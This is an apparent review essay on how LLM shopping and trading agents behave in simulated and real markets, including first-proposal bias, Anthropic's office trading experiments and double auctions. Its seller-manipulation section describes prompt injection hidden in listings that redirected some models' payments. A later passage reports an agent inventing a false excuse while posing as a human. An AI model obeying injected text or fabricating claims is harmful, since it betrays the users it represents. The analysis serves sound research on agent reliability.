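| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The size of the advantage is uncertain because all the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then rest on 14 first proposals and a single third one. GPT-4.1 also falls outside the paper's range. In the contractor market, it accepted the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. The preference itself is very unlikely to be due to chance, since an agent choosing at random among three proposals would have about a two-in-a-million probability of taking the first at least 14 times out of 15.

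It is less clear that quality lost out to speed. In a related test, Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses and varied only their position in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often, while Qwen3-4B chose the last more often. Bansal and colleagues do not say whether the businesses in the proposal test were also identical. If they were, the customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal. An agent might also have compared prices by text message before asking the best business for a proposal, and it would then be sensible to accept at once. Something like this may explain how Gemini 2.5 Flash beat random choice among suitable businesses under perfect search, despite nearly always taking the first proposal.

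Accepting the first proposal hurts the customer when proposals differ and the agent has not compared them beforehand. If Alice's agent pays for whichever of the three proposals arrives first, and each is equally likely to be first, her average utility is $4.33 instead of $11.99. No agent has to be selfish for this to happen. Alice's agent is trying to get her the best deal, and the restaurants' agents can be honest about their prices.

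More generally, suppose a fraction q of the proposals meet every requirement and the average price is P. A satisfactory order is worth 2P, so an agent that takes the first proposal unchecked gets

2P × q − P = (2q − 1)P

on average. This is zero when half of the proposals are suitable and negative when fewer are. A longer list of search results can lower q by leading the agent to write to less suitable businesses, which is the mechanism that Bansal and colleagues propose for the decline.

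An agent that checks the requirements but still takes the first suitable proposal loses much less. If prices are normally distributed and there are three suitable proposals, its only loss is that it pays on average 0.85 standard deviations more than the cheapest one. The business receives the difference, so total welfare does not fall.

GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time, yet its welfare fell by only 4.3 per cent as the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the least of any model. This habit alone therefore cannot explain the decline in welfare. GPT-4o contacted few businesses, and most of them must have been reasonable choices. Accepting the first proposal therefore reduces welfare most when a model also contacts unsuitable businesses.

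If agents behaved like this in a real market, businesses would also have less reason to improve. Restaurant C would gain more customers by answering a second sooner than by charging a dollar less. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to compete to respond ever faster, though they did not simulate this.

A prisoner's dilemma score measures none of this. In the dilemma, both players move at the same time, each knows all the payoffs, and neither can wait for another partner. The score records how often a model gives up points for the other player's benefit. Alice's agent never faces that choice, since it can help or harm only Alice. A model that always cooperates in the dilemma and one that always defects could both accept the first proposal every time.

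The ultimatum game is a slightly closer match, but its responder considers only one offer and so, in theory, accepts anything above zero. In a market with other sellers, the same rule leads customers to accept the first proposal they receive. A better game for predicting this habit would present several offers in sequence and let the player wait, as economists' search models do.

### Manipulation by sellers

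The third experiment tested whether businesses could win customers through dishonest descriptions. Some descriptions listed fake awards and certificates, some cited invented reviews, and some contained false warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in the description that looks like an instruction to the agent reading it. The milder version was an instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one added a made-up emergency involving its rivals.

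Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses that used fake credentials or false claims of popularity.

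This counts as exploitation here because the business gains by abusing the customer's trust. However, the researchers wrote the dishonest descriptions themselves, so the experiment shows which models fall for such tactics, but not whether a model that cooperates in games would sell more honestly than one that defects.

### Comparison with game scores

Three of the models in the manipulation test have scores in Affonso's games. For GPT-4o, the closest model with scores is GPT-4o Mini, so that comparison is indirect. The table also includes scores from *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, such as a minister deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the payoffs of a standard game. The score for the prisoner's dilemma is the percentage of choices that serve the two players' combined welfare.

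| Model | Cooperation rate | Cooperation after a defection | Dilemma score in risk scenarios | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 8.8 | 75 | almost complete |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 1.5 | none | high |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 11.1 | none | high, with one weakness |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 (Mini) | 18.3 (Mini) | 79 | low |

Among the first three models, the more cooperative a model was, the better it resisted manipulation. Three models are a small sample, however, and GPT-4o does not fit the pattern. It scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the risk scenarios, given a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between repeated runs. In the market, GPT-4o was among the easiest models to manipulate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest.

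The rate of cooperation after a defection seems more relevant, because a model that keeps cooperating with a defector can be exploited. By this measure, GPT-4o Mini is the most exploitable of the four and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes next, which roughly fits the market results. The fit may still be a coincidence, because the two settings probably test different skills. A player in Affonso's games sees a true record of its opponent's moves, while a customer's agent has to recognise a lie in a description.

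How often a model cooperates also depends on which games are used. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 20 per cent of Affonso's rounds and 84 per cent of Cobben and colleagues' dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 57 per cent of Affonso's rounds and 18 per cent of the dilemmas.

The evidence on welfare is even more limited. Of the five models in the experiment that varied the number of search results, only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have scores in Affonso's games. GPT-4.1 is the more cooperative of the two and obtained more welfare with both 3 and 100 results, but two models can show only that the direction matches. Substituting related models for the missing ones gives no clearer pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most cooperative substitute and GPT-5 Mini the least, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained the lowest welfare with 100 results and GPT-5 the highest with 3.

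The results also give little support to the prediction that more capable models get better prices. GPT-5 led only when the list was short, and consumer welfare depends on whether the order was right as well as on the price. The other predictions are about shared resources, repeated meetings or agreements between strangers, and this market has none of these.

### Limits and newer models

Bansal and colleagues point out that their market is static. No agent learns from earlier purchases, and a restaurant that sells Alice a meal without live music loses no future customers by doing so. Reciprocity, which accounts for much of the cooperation in repeated games, therefore cannot develop. The all-or-nothing utility is also strict, since a real customer would usually get some value from a good meal without live music.

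*BazaarBench* (2026) addresses some of these limits by simulating a second-hand market with 100 agents that both buy and sell. Its inventories come from a sample of more than 20,000 eBay items, and each market runs for 30 simulated days. The base markets use GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers then switch 20 agents to another model, while all the agents keep their possessions and histories. They record safety failures and link them to the affected transactions, so they can study how one model behaves among agents running on another.

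Several studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still settle too early. In *PrefBench* (2026), the agents were sellers who did not know how much each buyer would pay. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each ended at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations in the first round, even though their instructions warned against aiming only for immediate acceptance. More than 99 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal, but the sellers earned far less than they would have by following a simple rule for making gradual concessions. Because these agents were selling, the result concerns haste in general more than the order in which proposals arrive.

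Order effects also make it harder to measure shopping agents' preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more a seller can charge when its listing includes a given marketing cue, and found that agents strongly favoured options presented early. *PriceBench* (2026) requires models to pass a test for this bias before it studies their preferences as booking agents. Otherwise, an apparent preference for a brand might only reflect where the brand appeared.

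Training may reduce the problem. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers who all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, regardless of budget. The untrained agent pursued the highest opening bidder and ignored the other two, one of whom had a much larger budget. After reinforcement learning, in which it practised and received rewards for good results, the agent first quoted the list price of $34.99 to each buyer in turn and watched how they responded. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and eventually paid $32.50. The trained agent captured 84.7 per cent of the available surplus, compared with 1.5 per cent for the untrained one. These figures come from a single pair of example negotiations, so they illustrate what the agent learned but are weak evidence of the average improvement.

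## Project Deal and Project Swap: agents trading real belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their own belongings, including a snowboard, a lab-grown ruby and a broken folding bike, whereas the customers in Microsoft's market ordered imaginary meals. Anthropic honoured the deals in only one of its markets, where it counted 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second study in 2026 used books instead of household goods.

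The office market is an unusually direct test of whether game scores predict market results, because it compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Affonso had tested both in games. Opus got better prices than Haiku in the market, even though it had cooperated much more often in the games and so might have been expected to be generous and get worse prices.

### How the office market worked

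Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each participant had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

The agents traded in a channel on the company's Slack. A program picked one agent at a time at random, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary English without a fixed procedure. Once trading began, the owners could not approve a deal, correct a mistake or give new instructions.

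For example, Rowan, who bought the folding bike, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent announced, in character, that it was looking for any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent offered the folding bike for about $75 and said the tyres and latch needed work. Rowan's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed meeting halfway, and they settled on $65.

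The seller's agent had thus disclosed the faulty latch without any rule that forced it to. It also asked for $25 less than the buyer had just said it could spend. Rowan might not have wanted to pay $100 for a bike in that condition, but this does not look like hard bargaining. (Other researchers have tested directly what happens when agents disclose how much they value an item.)

Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. Participants learned which one only after answering a survey about the results of all four.

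### Comparing an item with itself

Suppose Opus agents had sold their goods for $25 on average and Haiku agents for $18. The Opus agents might just have represented people with better things. Assigning the models at random makes such an imbalance less likely, but with only 69 people, a few expensive items can still shift an average by several dollars.

Comparing the same item across markets solves this problem. The price of item i in market r can be written as

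price = a_i + b_r + s × S + t × B + chance,

where a_i is what the item usually sells for and b_r is how high prices are in that market overall. S is 1 if Opus sells and 0 if Haiku does, and B is the same for the buyer. The aim is to find s and t, the effects of having Opus on each side. If the same item sells in two markets, subtracting one price from the other removes a_i, because the bike is the same bike in both. What remains is the difference between the markets, the effect of the models, and chance.

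Anthropic did this in two ways. The simpler method uses the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once with Opus as the seller's agent and once with Haiku. The fuller method estimates s and t together from all 782 deals in the four markets, relying mainly on the 161 items that sold at least twice. The all-Opus markets cannot show a difference between the models, but they help establish each item's usual price.

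The table gives the main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
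| Purchase price, all deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so Anthropic is right that a few dollars matter. However, the extra $2.68 Opus earned as a seller is an average over all items, and expensive items can raise it much more than cheap ones. The mean price of $20.05 is therefore a fairer comparison. Relative to that price, Opus earned about 13 per cent more as a seller and paid about 12 per cent less as a buyer.

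These estimates are imprecise. Working back from the p-values gives a plausible range of about 25 cents to $5 for the seller's advantage and about 50 cents to $4.40 for the buyer's. The bike and the ruby are also far from typical, since their prices differed by $27 and $30, about ten times the average effect.

Another weakness is that Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, since agents chose whom to approach and when to accept. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, its higher prices came partly from searching rather than haggling. This makes no difference to the owner, but it matters for a comparison with bargaining games, where the opponent is fixed. For example, Opus asked $60 for the ruby, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Of the $30 gap, $20 was already there in the asking prices, and another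 $5 came from competition between buyers.

### Who paid for the advantage

A higher price only moves surplus from buyer to seller. The estimates imply that switching the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and switching the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45. If both sides switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Opus therefore gives a trader a price advantage only against someone with a weaker agent. An item sold by Opus to Haiku would bring $5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus.

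Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the buyer's effect of $2.45. The two averages cover different goods, which probably explains much of the excess. Opus may also gain more against a weak opponent than adding the two effects would suggest.

The extra deals look like a clearer gain in welfare, since each one should leave both sides better off. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant took part in 5.4 deals, so two more is a large increase. Most of the extra deals were probably purchases, because participants listed about eight items each, and raising the chance of selling each one by 6.6 percentage points adds only about half a sale.

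But an Opus agent could have got its extra deals by reaching a seller before a Haiku agent did, which would leave the total unchanged. There is no sign in the counts that a market with more Opus agents produced more trade. The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, and the other three had 596, or about 199 each. Unless the second all-Opus market had more than 224, the two mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one.

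More purchases are not always good for the owner either. One participant's agent correctly inferred his taste but had no information about what he already owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to one he had.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, since they would be dealing with colleagues. Others told their agents to start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and classified participants by whether they had asked for aggressive bargaining.

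These instructions had no clear effect. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). They sold for about $6 more, but their owners had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also easily be chance (p = 0.78). The agents were able to follow instructions about style, as the one playing a cowboy stayed in character throughout.

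This evidence is weaker than the evidence about models, because the participants chose their own instructions. People who want an aggressive agent may also own better things or overvalue them. Comparing the same item across the four markets can't rule this out, since its owner's instructions were the same in all of them. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed. Warm and aggressive prompts also led to different results in the large negotiation competition at MIT.

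The asking price is also an instruction, and it may be the one that affected the outcome. When Opus was selling, the final prices for the bike and the ruby were both within $10 of its first price. This fits the earlier finding that opening offers largely determine agreements between agents. Telling an agent to be tough but letting it open at a modest price may change only its tone.

### Losses that owners did not notice

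After the trading, 61 participants ranked the four sets of deals that their agents had made. Twenty-eight of them had Opus as their agent in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus deals higher and 11 ranked their Haiku deals higher. A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in three if people had no preference (p = 0.345).

Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing.

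That may be true, but the survey was too small to establish it. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus deals for the result to be significant. If 61 per cent of all users truly preferred their Opus deals, the same share as in the sample, a survey of this size would give a significant result only about one time in six. An average fairness rating near 4 could also result from some deals favouring one side and others favouring the other.

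The loss was small enough that people could plausibly have overlooked it. A participant with 5.4 deals, half of them sales, would lose about $14 in total by having Haiku instead of Opus. Each market also gave that participant a different set of things. Someone who got a book they had wanted for years in the Haiku market could notice the slightly higher price and still reasonably rank that market first, because the price comparison leaves out how much they wanted the book.

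The participants at least saw all four results. In an ordinary market, an owner would see only one and couldn't know that another agent could have sold the bike for $65. This could make it harder for competition to improve agents. In *CoopEval*, results improved when successful models replaced unsuccessful ones, but users can only switch to a better agent if they can recognise it. In an economic analysis of agents as market participants, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend on their quality and on how users weigh good decisions against saved effort. If users can't judge the quality of the decisions, they may choose by saved effort alone. In Anthropic's survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this one, although the survey contains little evidence that they could tell a good agent from a worse one.

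### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent running on a Claude model then went to an open trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check the agents' judgement against the owners' own preferences, which the first experiment had not recorded.

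Ten books form 45 pairs. The agents agreed with their owners about which book ranked higher in 61 per cent of these pairs, or about 27. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after such a short chat, though random guessing would give 50 per cent.

According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a book that the other would prefer, and each agent has a 61 per cent chance of judging correctly which book its owner would like better. Both agents will recognise that the swap is good only 37 per cent of the time (0.61 × 0.61). If the swap would instead leave both owners worse off, the agents will still agree to it 15 per cent of the time (0.39 × 0.39). Better haggling can't prevent either mistake, because each agent is pursuing what it believes its owner wants.

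One can also estimate how much value is lost. Assume that an owner's enjoyment of different books follows a bell curve, and so do the agent's guesses about it. The share of pairs on which they agree is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the guesses and the truth. An agreement of 61 per cent gives a correlation of about 0.34. Now let the agent get whichever of ten books it thinks best, with no competition from anyone else. On average, the owner receives only 34 per cent of the improvement over a random book that a perfectly informed agent would have achieved. The true figure for the office market will differ, since real tastes need not follow a bell curve and several people may want the same book. Still, the estimate suggests that a longer interview could be worth more than a better negotiator.

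Games do not test whether an agent can guess its own payoffs, because the rules state them. An agent looking for a book has to make that guess before it can decide whether to cooperate, bargain or walk away. If it guesses badly, its owner can end up with the wrong book even when every agent is honest and generous.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model influenced negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This strengthens the first experiment's result because the researchers chose the instructions, which rules out differences between the people who ask for aggressive agents and those who don't. The many reruns also make it less likely that a few unusual deals produced the result. However, which factor matters more depends on how much the models and the instructions differed. If the experiment compared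 a very large model with a very small one, but a polite prompt with a slightly less polite one, the choice of model would almost automatically matter more.

### Cooperative in games, better paid in the market

Opus cooperated more in Affonso's games partly because of the opponents it faced, but Opus is probably still the more cooperative of the two models. It also had the highest trust score of all 25 models, at 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

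Opus sold for more than Haiku and paid less, the opposite of what we would expect if a model that gives up points for others also gives up dollars for them. The cooperation score therefore failed to predict even the direction of the price differences. The two results count as one failure because they come from the same pair of models.

A cooperation score probably doesn't imply this prediction, though. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points, and the other player gains 3. When a seller lowers a price by a dollar, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. A model that acts to maximize the total gain therefore has a reason to cooperate in the dilemma and to complete worthwhile deals, but not to sell cheaply.

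Cooperation and bargaining may therefore be separate traits, as Affonso concludes, but the larger Claude models never bargained with other models in Affonso's games. The office market partly fills that gap, because Opus bargained there against Haiku and against copies of itself. The games still don't predict whether Opus or Haiku would get the better price, because Affonso reports a narrow range of demands for Anthropic's models, and that range doesn't show which of the two asked for more.

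In a second set of games, Cobben and colleagues paired models with one another in scenarios about AI risks, and Opus 4.5 was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models. But in the office market, an agent that bought from Opus instead of Haiku paid $2.68 more. A model that is a good partner when both sides can gain from cooperating can evidently still be an expensive one when they are dividing a fixed sum.

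Affonso nevertheless expects cooperative models to produce better total outcomes in negotiations, joint ventures and shared resources. The number of deals in the all-Opus market does not support this for negotiations, but deal count is a crude measure, since a few very valuable trades can be worth more than many trivial ones. The participants' stated prices would give a better estimate if people were honest about their limits.

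Opus did better than Haiku, but this doesn't show that Opus bargains hard in absolute terms. Both may have accepted worse deals than they could have gotten, as the demand game suggests and the bike sale seems to illustrate. If so, an agent from another developer that asked for more could have beaten both.

The office market was also a weak test of whether agents would behave honestly, because they had little to gain from deception. The participants were volunteers who worked together, the typical item cost $12, Anthropic had given everyone the money to spend, and people met in person to hand over the goods. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents working for companies may face very different incentives. All the agents also ran on models from the same developer, so they may share habits, such as offering to meet halfway,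 that work well only when the other side has them too. The agents in the live book market were also Claude models, so that study has the same limitation.

A market that rewarded dishonesty might show differences between Opus and Haiku that the office market did not. There were small signs that agents won't always be honest. One agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human on the internet. The made-up excuse did no harm, and the outing took place, but a false claim about a bike's condition could harm the buyer.

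The result is hard to interpret mainly because Opus is both more cooperative and more capable than Haiku. Its cooperativeness may have cost its users some money, while its greater skill more than made up for the loss. Separating the two effects would require models that are close in ability but differ in cooperation. Affonso's scores suggest two suitable pairs. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.3 and much more cooperative, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than Gemini 3 Pro and less cooperative. If the newer model got better prices in both pairs, skill would be the likely explanation. If the more cooperative model got worse prices in both, then cooperation does lead to worse prices, and Opus's greater skill hid this effect in the comparison with Haiku.

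## Auctions and goods markets under different rules and information

In the office market, Anthropic kept the rules the same and changed the models. Economists who run laboratory markets more often fix what the goods are worth to each trader and change the rules of exchange or what the traders know. Several experiments from 2026 did this with language-model agents. These experiments help show the limit on how well a game profile can predict welfare, since a profile describes only the traders and not the market's rules or their information.

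### A double auction worked by hand

In a double auction, buyers name prices called bids and sellers name prices called asks. A trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. The table shows a small market that Chupilkin (2026) gave to language-model agents in *Artificial Institutions*. Each buyer wants one unit and each seller has one.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus if they trade |
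|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 85 | −35 |

The maximum surplus is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, because a fourth trade would reduce the total. At any single price between 65 and 70, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell. Economists call this match between supply and demand the competitive equilibrium. No trader can calculate these prices, since each knows only their own value or cost. Yet in 1962 Vernon Smith found that people trading in a double auction reach such prices within a few rounds.

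### Traders that bid at random

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) recounts a 1993 experiment in which Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with one line of code. Each computerised seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory or strategy, and their only restriction was that they could not offer to trade at a loss. They captured about 99 per cent of the maximum surplus, almost the same share as MBA students trading with the same values and costs.

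The rules produce this result by favouring buyers with high values and sellers with low costs. In the table above, the buyer with a value of 50 cannot outbid a buyer who offers 60, and the seller with a cost of 85 cannot undercut one who asks 70. The most valuable trades therefore tend to go through, provided the traders get several attempts. Suppose one buyer has a value of 1, one seller has a cost of 0, and each names a random price in between. The bid reaches the ask only half the time, so a single round captures half the surplus on average. In Sunder's simplest model, which adds competing traders, further rounds raise the worst-case share of surplus captured from 50 to 81 per cent.

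If traders with no dispositions can capture 99 per cent of the surplus, then knowing the traders' dispositions can add little to a prediction of welfare in that market. A cooperative model and a selfish one could both come close to the maximum, though they might divide the surplus differently. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that good rules matter even more when the traders are software with opaque objectives.

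Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject part of this argument. They point out that no real market could stop a buyer from bidding more than a good is worth to her, because the organisers don't know that value. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a trait of the traders, and without it Gode and Sunder's markets were no longer efficient. Prices also varied about five times as much as they do with people. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original result and found that it depends on a subtle, previously unnoticed feature of the trading protocol. Gode and Sunder's experiment thus supports a narrower claim, that under suitable rules markets can be efficient even when traders have very limited rationality.

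### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin ran the four-buyer market under five sets of rules. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each set. In a call market, everyone submits one sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept the best standing offer or post their own. In a posted-offer market, sellers post fixed prices and buyers choose among them, and a posted-bid market reverses the roles. In bilateral bargaining, a program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side names one price. The table gives the percentage of the maximum surplus that the agents captured.

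| Rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 63.8 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 89.1 | 80.4 | 35.2 | 81.4 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 74.8 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Posted bids | 85.8 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 57.1 | 54.4 | 81.0 | 33.2 | 56.4 |

In a standard breakdown of the variation among the 20 results, the rules account for roughly 32 per cent, the model for 22 per cent, and particular combinations of the two, together with chance, for 46 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was the best of the four models in the call market but by far the worst in the continuous auction, so a single score per model could not have predicted both results.

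Part of the loss in bilateral bargaining was unavoidable, because random pairing sometimes matches a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. Even if every agent had named its true value or cost, the pairs would have captured only 84 per cent of the maximum on average. Gemini's 81 per cent is therefore close to the most it could have achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured only 33 per cent, mostly because buyers offered less than sellers asked.

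The rules also changed who gained, with buyers receiving 84 per cent of the surplus when sellers posted prices and 14 per cent when buyers did. In the ultimatum game, theory predicts that the side making the offer keeps nearly everything, but here that side got only a small share. Competition between the traders posting prices probably explains some of this, since each had three rivals.

Three of the models, all but GPT-5, have cooperation scores in Affonso's games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest score, but it captured the least surplus of the three under every set of rules except the continuous auction, where it narrowly came first. These results do not support Affonso's expectation that cooperative models produce better total outcomes in negotiations.

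### One cent at a time

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's 1962 experiment with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven buyers had values from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. The equilibrium price is $2.00 and the maximum surplus is $7.50. In each of five rounds, a program picked an agent at random up to 300 times. The chosen agent could improve on the best price from its own side, accept the best price from the other side, or wait. The instructions were to maximise profit. All agents in a market ran on the same model, and each model played ten times.

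| Traders | Trades per round | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Surplus captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 53% |
| People, in Smith's experiment | 5.6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |

Trades and surplus are averages over the five rounds, and dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00. The smallest model came closest to the human pattern, and only its prices settled from round to round. All three models fell well short of the 99 per cent that random bidding achieved in Gode and Sunder, though that figure is not an exact benchmark because Gode and Sunder used different values and costs.

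Most of the agents' price changes were one-cent improvements. This makes sense for each agent, because one cent is enough to get the best price on its side of the market while giving up as little profit as possible. But closing a one-dollar gap one cent at a time takes about 100 turns, a third of the round. Gemini's agents typically accepted a price once the gap had shrunk to about 50 cents. GPT-5.4's agents waited until it was almost zero, and many rounds ended before they had traded. Random bidders avoid this problem because their offers vary widely, so a bid soon exceeds an ask.

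The 300-turn limit therefore matters a great deal. Struski and colleagues concede that GPT-5.4 might have completed more trades with more time, though they argue that a slow market is also less efficient. This seems right for goods that spoil or prices that change, but less so for a bicycle. A prisoner's dilemma score does not measure how long an agent will hold out for another cent. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Affonso's games, but its market captured less surplus.

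### When everyone knows everything

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, kept the rules fixed and changed what the agents knew. They tested ten models in several settings, including a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted one sealed price, and all six agents ran on the same model. In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they also saw every exact value and cost. For five of the models, the table gives the share of the maximum surplus that the agents captured across 30 markets.

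| Model | Rankings only | All values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with full information, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. Simple theory suggests the opposite. A person deciding alone can't lose from extra information, because they can ignore it. Private information can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides, so revealing it should allow more of these trades to happen.

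For example, suppose a good is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. If neither knows the other's number, each may make a cautious offer, so the buyer bids 65, the seller asks 55, and they trade at 60. If both numbers are public, the buyer bids 45, knowing the seller would still profit, and the seller asks 75, knowing the buyer would too. The bid is below the ask, so they do not trade and lose the whole surplus of 40.

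With value v, cost c, bid b and ask a, the buyer is demanding v − b of the surplus and the seller a − c. They trade only if

(v − b) + (a − c) ≤ v − c,

that is, if their demands do not exceed the surplus. This is the Nash demand game, in which every exact division is an equilibrium. Full information tells both sides how much there is to divide but not which division to expect. In the example, each side demands 35 out of 40.

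The data fit this explanation. With full information, sellers of every model set their asks further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs still submitted the best prices. Ranking the bids and asks to pair traders, then completing every profitable trade, would have captured more than 99 per cent of the surplus. The losses were largest in markets where the least valuable worthwhile trade had a surplus of 35 to 50, which left the most room for disagreement over price. When that surplus was only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with full information.

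Scores from the demand game would have predicted behaviour here poorly. In Affonso's version, Anthropic's models asked for so little that two of them would always have agreed. The comparison is indirect because Affonso did not test Opus 5.5. Erdogan and colleagues also gave different instructions, telling agents to maximise their own expected payoff.

In a separate test, one buyer and one seller took turns making offers with full information. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement from 0, when one side gets everything, to 1, for an equal split. Opus 5.5's agreements were much more equal when the two sides could exchange more messages. They averaged 0.24 (a split of about 94 to 6) when only one offer was possible, and 0.92 (about 64 to 36) with up to six messages. Grok 4.7 did not improve in this way. At six messages, full information raised its agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent,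 but the score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17, mostly to the benefit of whoever made the first offer.

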